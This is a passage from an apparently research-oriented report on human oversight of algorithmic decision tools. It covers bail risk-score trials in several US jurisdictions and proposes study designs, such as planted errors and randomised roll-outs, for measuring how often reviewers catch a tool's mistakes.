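The Kentucky and Virginia studies show that judges often overrode the score, but not how often they were right to. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this question in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to use a risk score for bail.

A judge can disagree with an algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss court or are rearrested. The algorithm could also release 70%, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. If 18% of that group would miss court or be rearrested, the judge's overrides have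 raised that rate by 2 percentage points.

The 18% is hard to measure because judges jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so judges saw similar low-scoring defendants, though they released different shares of them. If, for example, judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct among 16% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 17%, extending the line gives 18% for a judge who releases them all.

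By this method, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did worse than a coin flip would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the study covers only 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates alone could not have distinguished the two groups. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing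 a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in an experiment. In 2014 its Community Justice Council, which brings together local officials, reviewed practice elsewhere and decided that the county might need a validated risk score. The council was also concerned about racial disparities. The county began introducing the PSA in December 2016 (Dane County Community Justice Council, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, 2024). The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation.

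In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they came in. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. In every case, she had the police officer's account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers. She then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that costs the defendant nothing.

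In the interim data on 1,891 cases, judges granted signature bonds to 705 of the 943 defendants without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one. There were hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but their decisions changed little overall.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the decisions had become more accurate. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups:

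needless bail with score − needless bail without score = harmless releases without score − harmless releases with score

All terms are shares of the group. The equation holds because the share of harmless people is the same in both groups on average, and each harmless person gets either a signature bond or needless bail. In Imai and colleagues' interim data, 52.4% of defendants without a printout received a signature bond and were not arrested for a new crime, compared with 53.1% of defendants with a printout. The score thus reduced needless bail by about 0.7 percentage points, a difference well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any type of misconduct, and no sign that judges overrode the recommendation more skilfully when they could see it.

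They also found that following the recommendation in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed. This result and the one from the mid-Atlantic city seem to conflict because the two studies make different comparisons. Dane County's rules recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. A stricter rule produces more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judges do. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed.

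*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole assignment period, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judges who had the score moved some decisions towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants whose judge had the score were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose judge did not, and there were no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

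Two explanations are more likely than overrides. Danser and colleagues suspect that the score distinguished poorly between safe and risky people in Dane County, and that bail hardly deterred anyone. They estimate that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, outcomes would have changed little even if judges had followed every recommendation.

The same judges handled cases with and without the score, so they may have picked up its logic and applied it when they had no printout. That would make the score's effect look smaller than it was. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how such an estimate changes with how strongly judges respond to a score.

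### What an override rate measures

A similar trial in four Utah counties used the same PSA scores with local rules of its own. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report 9,855 first arrests there. Utah's judges decided from documents alone, without a hearing. The two trials show how often judges disagreed with the recommendation, both when they saw it and when they did not:

| Share of all cases | Dane County, not shown | Dane County, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
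|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge harsher than recommended | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than recommended | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing judges the recommendation reduced disagreement by only about 6 percentage points. Dane County's judges agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 70% without seeing it, so most of that agreement was not deference. Utah's judges mostly set cash bail as they would have without the recommendation, so the fact that they disagreed with it more than half the time is little evidence of vigilance.

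The override rate also depends on where policymakers set the cut-off. In Kentucky, 90% of cases qualified for release without money bail under the new default, but judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted judges to grant such release more often, so they could be expected to override the default frequently, however accurate the score was.

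Random overrides can produce a respectable catch rate while making decisions worse. If a tool gives wrong yes-or-no advice in 20% of cases and a judge overrides half of its recommendations at random, her catch rate is 50%. But she also reverses half of the correct recommendations, so half of all cases end up wrong, compared with 20% if she had always followed the tool. Judges who did not want a score may be more prone to random overrides than staff who chose their tool, but none of these studies compares the two groups.

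Some evidence suggests that Utah's judges did not override the score at random. When they saw the score, 14.8% of the people they gave cash bail against its advice were rearrested within two years, compared with 11.8% of those they released in line with it. The judges may have noticed risks that the score missed. But the difference is small, given that they overrode 72% of the recommendations to release, and cash bail may itself have affected who was rearrested.

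### Who bears the blame

Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Most state judges have to win re-election or reappointment, and a needless detention rarely makes the news. Like insurers that wrongly deny a claim, judges bear little of the harm from a needless detention, but their reason for erring on that side is often to keep their jobs rather than to save money.

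Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to their usual behavior soon after it. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement did not reflect better use of the algorithm.

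A score can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. After Virginia introduced the sex offender score, which only allowed for longer sentences, judges on balance sent fewer sex offenders to prison, and for shorter periods. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, though they cannot confirm it. In New Jersey, jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk score. The governor appoints judges there, and both governors of the period supported the reform. But New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the score may explain little of the decline.

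Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) evaluated a programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences. The programme cut the hours they spent in jail by 43%, raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, and did not significantly change rearrests. These cases were easier than most that judges see, but detention fell much more than it did under the advisory default.

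Online volunteers don't face this blame. Experiments with them may therefore overstate how readily judges will accept advice to release someone, and understate how readily judges will accept advice to detain someone when an election is near. The direction of the error can vary even within one courthouse, depending on what the tool recommends and when the next election is.

### Limits of the comparison

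The court evidence comes from simple tools. A judge can read a twelve-question checklist and see what it leaves out, such as a defendant's new job. Current AI can read the whole file and write a fluent argument for its recommendation, which might make judges override it less, whether it is right or wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a language model, Llama3, in place of the PSA and found that, like the PSA, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. But they gave it only the PSA's inputs, and it is far weaker than today's models, so the result is only weak evidence about current systems.

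Measuring outcomes is another weak point. The estimate for the mid-Atlantic city relies on extending a trend to people judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extending it, which is reassuring, but no one can check the answer directly. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime because it depends on where the police patrol.

Even perfect rearrest data would not show which recommendations were wrong. Imai and colleagues point out in the Utah study that a risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that. Some people will commit a crime with or without cash bail, and cash bail may make others more likely to commit one. A judge who overrides the recommendation and releases a high-risk defendant because jail would do no good may therefore have made the better decision.

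Selection of sites remains a problem. Dane County's council wanted a rigorous evaluation, and judges in a county that never tests its score may use it quite differently.

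## Study designs that would close the gap

To learn how well people oversee decision tools at work, researchers can make their experiments more like a workplace or measure oversight in the workplace itself. Methods for both exist, but they cost more than an online experiment, and most require the deployer's cooperation.

### Recruiting the deployer's own reviewers

An experiment with people who check a tool's output for a living removes the difference between volunteers and real overseers, but working conditions in the experiment still differ from those on the job.

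Professionals are also expensive. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who study how access to AI changes people's performance. One had used law students to test AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, recruited mostly through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

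In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed people who oversee an AI as part of their job. For three months, eight university tutors each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. Someone who checks ten tables for a researcher would be unlikely to have either problem. But Faas and colleagues studied the tutors' experience of the work, and eight tutors would have been too few to estimate precisely what share of the assistant's errors they caught. At five conversations a week each, they would review about 480 in twelve weeks. If 5% of those contained an error, the estimate would be based on 24 errors, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

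Researchers also need to record why the organisation bought the tool. Managers asked years later may remember the reasons that sound best, so documents from before the purchase are better evidence. The useful details are how many minutes per case the organisation planned for, how many staff it expected to need, and who pays when a decision is wrong. A Senate subcommittee obtained a document of this kind, CVS's staffing plan for 2019, but few researchers could get one.

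### Copying the pace and the pay

Researchers can reproduce working conditions by giving participants the deployer's time per case, quota and form of pay. If they vary these at random across participants, they can measure how much each one changes the catch rate. A quota resembles workplace pressure more closely than a countdown does. Paying by the case gives participants a reason to hurry, much as a speed scorecard does for staff.

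Randomly assigning reviewers more or less time per case is easy in an online experiment. With real cases it raises an ethical problem, because some patients would get a hasty review by chance. Using cases that have already been decided avoids this problem, but reviewing them for an afternoon, even under realistic conditions, differs from doing the job for a year.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. Their paper, from July 2026, proposes measuring four effects. The following invented results, for reviewers six months into a trial, show how they differ:

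| Reviewer's history with the tool | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 88% |
| Has had it for six months | 83% |
| Had it for six months and loses it today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is 88 − 80, a gain of 8 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is 83 − 88, a loss of 5 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, a gain of 3 points, which is what an organisation gets from having the tool all the time. The *skilling effect* is 77 − 80, a loss of 3 points in how well these reviewers work alone. A one-session experiment measures something close to the immediate effect, so it would make this tool look almost three times as useful as it is.

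This kind of habituation may occur because reviewers have started to accept everything, or because they have grown tired of the tool and begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Planted errors would also help, because reviewers who accept everything catch fewer errors, while those who ignore the tool override more of its correct recommendations.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four effects. Some reviewers always have the tool and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. A trial with twelve monthly periods has 24 such schedules and therefore needs at least 24 reviewers. Many more would be better, because only a few people switch each month. If a researcher wants only the global effect, giving half the reviewers the tool throughout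 is more efficient.

The design also assumes that the tool stays the same and that reviewers don't influence one another. The first assumption is hard to meet with current AI. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model was refusing more requests after an unannounced update, and the earlier version was no longer available. The second assumption is doubtful in any office where people discuss their work.

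### Staggered roll-outs and encouragement

Deployers often introduce a tool at one site after another because they can't install it everywhere at once. If they let researchers randomize the order, sites still waiting can serve as a comparison group. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered this an underused and cheap opportunity, since the company is going to introduce the tool in phases anyway.

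A staggered roll-out measures the combined effect of the tool and the deployer's changes to the job, provided that the deployer changes quotas at each site as the tool arrives. If the deployer waits until every site has the tool and then cuts review time everywhere, the study ends too early to measure the effect of that cut. The results also apply only to organisations that adopt the tool. If managers choose the order, the keenest sites will probably go first, as the most promising households did in Opower's programme.

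Randomising individual cases within a site is easier, but Raji and Liu show how it can mislead. In one of their models, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation is more likely to follow it if she sees recommendations often:

share followed = b + a × (share of cases with a recommendation)

Suppose b is 30%, a is 40%, and the tool recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than the judge would choose it. If she sees the recommendation in half of her cases, as in the trial, she follows it in 50% of disagreements, and the detention rate in the cases where she sees it rises by 10 points. If she sees it in every case, she follows it in 70% of disagreements, and the rate rises by 14 points. The trial therefore underestimates the effect of a full roll-out by almost a third.

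A partial trial can also overestimate the effect. In another of Raji and Liu's models, a judge has a limited capacity to respond to warnings, so she becomes less likely to follow each one as she sees more. Raji and Liu therefore recommend randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the tool's output and others never do. Imai and colleagues checked for such spillovers in the Dane County data, but Raji and Liu explain that the check could have missed them because it reshuffled the order of the cases, which leaves the overall share with a score unchanged. Raji and Liu assumed these patterns of behaviour rather than observed them, so their results show that the bias is possible but not how common it is.

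Where staff may use a tool or leave it off, as the German radiologists could, researchers can randomise an encouragement, such as a reminder or a short demonstration. The effect of the tool on the people it persuades is

effect = (difference in outcome) / (difference in use)

If encouraging people to use a tool raises use from 40% to 70% and correct decisions from 80% to 81.5%, the estimated effect of using the tool is 1.5 / 0.3, or 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the 30% who used the tool because they were encouraged, not to the enthusiasts who would have used it anyway or the people who still refused. Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies uncertainty, so a margin of error of 1 point in the outcome becomes more than 3 points in the estimate. The method fails if the encouragement improves decisions in some other way, for instance if a demonstration of the tool teaches people to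 look more carefully. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone assigned to use a tool with everyone else as the main result, and reporting an estimate like this one only as a check.

### Known errors in live queues

These designs can measure a catch rate only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* why records of real cases seldom show which ones were wrong. The records often contain a substitute for what the decision-maker cares about, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of her medical need, so a recommendation can match the substitute and still be wrong for the patient.

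Airports get round a similar problem with "threat image projection", software that inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the baggage screener responds, the software tells her that the item was fictitious and records whether she spotted it. The airport thus learns how often its own staff find such items during a normal shift and at the normal pace.

A health insurer could do the same by adding closed cases with wrong recommendations to its reviewers' queues. The reviewers' decisions on those cases wouldn't harm any patient. Researchers could also alter recommendations on open cases, but the software would then have to stop each decision from taking effect, and a single failure could deny a patient treatment. Closed cases have a weakness that X-ray images don't, because a careful reviewer may want to phone the patient's doctor, and either she can't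 or the call reveals the test.

Planted errors should be rare. In a third model by Raji and Liu, people follow a tool less as they see it make more mistakes, so frequent planted errors would make reviewers unusually suspicious. If the tool errs in 2% of cases and researchers plant one error in every 200, reviewers see errors in about 2.5% of cases, far closer to normal than the 50% in some laboratory experiments. To estimate a catch rate to within 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 400 planted errors, and therefore 80,000 cases. At the speed ProPublica reported, Cigna's doctors would have reviewed that many in about 16 days.

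The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number. Participants in the emissions experiment caught spelling mistakes far more often than substantive errors, so a deployer could inflate its catch rate by planting only obvious mistakes. Researchers should plant errors that audits have found in the tool's real output.

Reviewers will also learn that someone is testing them, and many will probably check more carefully. That is a real improvement if the organisation never stops planting errors. But the catch rate then applies to an organisation that constantly tests its reviewers, and most don't.

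### An experiment with four groups

Researchers can plant errors at one insurer to measure how often its reviewers catch them, but this doesn't show whether a low catch rate comes from the kind of organisation that adopts AI decision tools or from the pace it sets for reviewers. To separate these causes, researchers need to vary both the kind of organisation and the pace in one experiment.

Suppose researchers recruit 30 health insurers that have bought a tool but not yet installed it, and 30 similar insurers that have not bought one. Each insurer sends ten reviewers to be tested. The researchers should test the adopters before installation, because months of use might change how their reviewers work, and that change would look like a selection effect. They can repeat the test six months later to measure that change.

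All 600 reviewers use the same tool and the same pool of 800 closed requests for treatment. A panel of clinicians with no time limit has already decided each request. The tool wrongly denies 20 of the requests and wrongly approves another 20. Within each insurer, a lottery gives five reviewers a quota of 60 cases an hour and the other five a quota of 240, which allows 60 or 15 seconds per case. Everyone works for three hours and 20 minutes, so the first group gets a random 200 of the requests and the second gets all 800. The hours are equal because an employer that cuts review time normally assigns more cases instead of shortening the workday. Any case a reviewer does not finish counts as an accepted recommendation.

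The outcomes are the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly override. Invented results might look like this, with the residual error calculated from the formula in the opening section:

| | Catch rate | Wrong overrides | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters, 60 seconds | 70% | 5% | 6.25% |
| Non-adopters, 15 seconds | 45% | 4% | 6.55% |
| Adopters, 60 seconds | 64% | 3% | 4.65% |
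| Adopters, 15 seconds | 30% | 2% | 5.40% |

In the table, comparing adopters with non-adopters at the same pace isolates the effect of selection, which lowers the catch rate by 6 percentage points at 60 seconds per case and by 15 at 15 seconds. Comparing the two paces within the same kind of insurer isolates the effect of working conditions. The faster pace lowers the catch rate by 34 points among adopters and 25 among non-adopters. A study of non-adopters at 60 seconds per case would therefore overestimate the catch rate of adopters at 15 seconds by 40 points. A law that guaranteed 60 seconds per case would raise the adopters' catch rate from 30% to 64%, leaving a 6-point gap due to selection.

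The adopters in this example catch fewer errors than the non-adopters at either pace, but they also wrongly override fewer correct recommendations. Because the tool is right 95% of the time, they make fewer wrong decisions overall. Only the adopters with 60 seconds do better than the tool without review, which would get 5% of cases wrong. Researchers should also report wrong denials and wrong approvals separately, because an insurer may have trained its staff to look for only one of them.

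At $72 an hour, the rate in the earlier model of review time, 2,000 hours of work would cost $144,000. Doctors would cost more, but the main obstacle is recruiting enough insurers, because the precision of the selection comparison depends on their number. If insurers' average catch rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, 30 insurers in each group would give a margin of error of about 5 points either way, however many reviewers each one sends. Halving that margin would take 120 insurers in each group. The effect of pace is easier to measure because the study would test both paces within every insurer.

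Testing whether haste harms adopters more than non-adopters would take even more data, because it means testing an interaction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, puts the sample needed for an interaction at about four times that for a main effect. It also recommends a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, which raises the required sample by roughly another 70%. Comparing adopters who bought the tool to save time with those who bought it to reduce errors would be harder still. If the 30 adopters split 20 to 10, the margin would be about 8 points.

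### Correcting for who took part

When only the more willing insurers or reviewers take part, researchers can reweight the results by recorded traits, as Eisemann and colleagues did with scans and radiologists. Reweighting doesn't remove any bias from unrecorded traits.

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, offer a way to judge how much such unrecorded traits would have to matter. Their approximation is

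bias ≈ Ψ × (C̄ₛ − C̄ₚ) × γ

C̄ₛ is the average of a recorded trait among participants, C̄ₚ is its average in the whole target population, and γ is how much the effect changes with the trait. The product of the last two factors is the bias that reweighting removes. Ψ, the selection ratio, scales it up or down to allow for unrecorded traits:

Ψ = 1 + Cov(effect, unrecorded reasons for taking part) / Cov(effect, recorded reasons for taking part)

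If the unrecorded reasons are unrelated to the effect, Ψ is 1 and reweighting is enough. If they bias the result as much as the recorded ones and in the same direction, Ψ is 2. Ψ is negative if they bias the result more than the recorded ones and in the opposite direction.

For oversight, the "effect" is the catch rate. Suppose reviewers at an insurer volunteer for a study and catch 65% of errors. Of the volunteers, 60% are sceptical of AI, compared with 45% of all the insurer's reviewers, and sceptics' catch rate is 20 percentage points higher than other reviewers'. The recorded bias is 0.15 × 20, or 3 points, so reweighting gives 62%. With Ψ = 2, the estimate is 59%. For the true rate to be as low as 50%, Ψ would have to be 5, so unrecorded traits would have to cause four times as much bias as scepticism does. Readers can't calculate Ψ from the data, but they can judge whether 5 is plausible,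 and it may well be if the researchers recorded little besides age and education.

Andrews and Oster applied the method to a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre, where about half the staff had volunteered. Volunteers had longer commutes and were more likely to have children. Adjusting for such differences raised the estimated gain in performance slightly, from 0.271 to 0.289. The true gain among all staff would be zero only if Ψ were −14.7, so they considered the result robust.

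The approximation holds when selection is weak and participants are a subset of the people the researcher wants to study. Reviewers who volunteer within an insurer fit that description, but online workers standing in for them don't.

Neither method helps if no participant worked at the deployer's pace, because there are no results at that pace to reweight. Andrews and Oster's formula assumes that every combination of traits in the target population sometimes appears in the study, so it does not cover this case.

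The researcher must then extrapolate beyond the data, and the result depends on the curve she picks. Suppose a study measures catch rates of 63% at 30 seconds per case and 86% at 60, and the deployer allows 1.2 seconds. The search formula from the earlier model fits both results and predicts a catch rate of about 4%, while a straight line through them predicts 41%. She would learn more from testing a few dozen participants at the real pace than from any correction, which is why the four-group experiment includes a short review time.

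### Deployers that refuse or prepare

The deployers most worth studying have the most to lose from a published catch rate. Paskov and colleagues had trouble even interviewing people at AI companies. They approached 53 researchers, and only one of the 16 who took part worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to reach others. They suspect confidentiality rules more than lack of interest. The interviewees expected that three of their 16 studies would never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One said that a contract can protect the right to publish, but a researcher who depends on a company for access has little power to insist on that protection.

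A deployer that agrees to a test can still prepare for it. An insurer that knows the date, for example, can lower quotas that week or assign its best reviewers. Researchers can make this harder by planting errors on random days over several months and comparing review times on those days with the rest of the year. To look good throughout, an insurer would have to keep its quotas low the whole time, which would benefit its patients.

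Refusals are harder to deal with, but researchers can at least publish how many organisations they asked, what kind they were and why some declined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that researchers register their plans in advance and state where their findings should not be applied, which here would include organisations unlike those that agreed to take part. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies. Public bodies have more leverage than researchers. Medicare, for example, could make planted cases a condition of its contracts with the WISeR companies.

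### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law will give authorities some of this leverage. Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Deployers' duties under Article 26 include assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring how it operates, and keeping its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page adds that the duty to keep logs covers only automatically generated logs under the deployer's control, and that financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of EU financial services law.

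Neither article sets a minimum review time or catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias, as an open challenge. Technical standards might fill the gap, but they are late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

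The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products regulated by EU safety law.

If a system's logs show when a reviewer opened and closed each case, an authority could use them to calculate review times, but not a catch rate, because the logs don't show which recommendations were wrong. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for studying habituation. A deployer that cuts its review time a year after installing a tool may by then have deleted its earlier review-time records, so researchers who want that comparison have to arrange before the tool is installed for the deployer to keep them.
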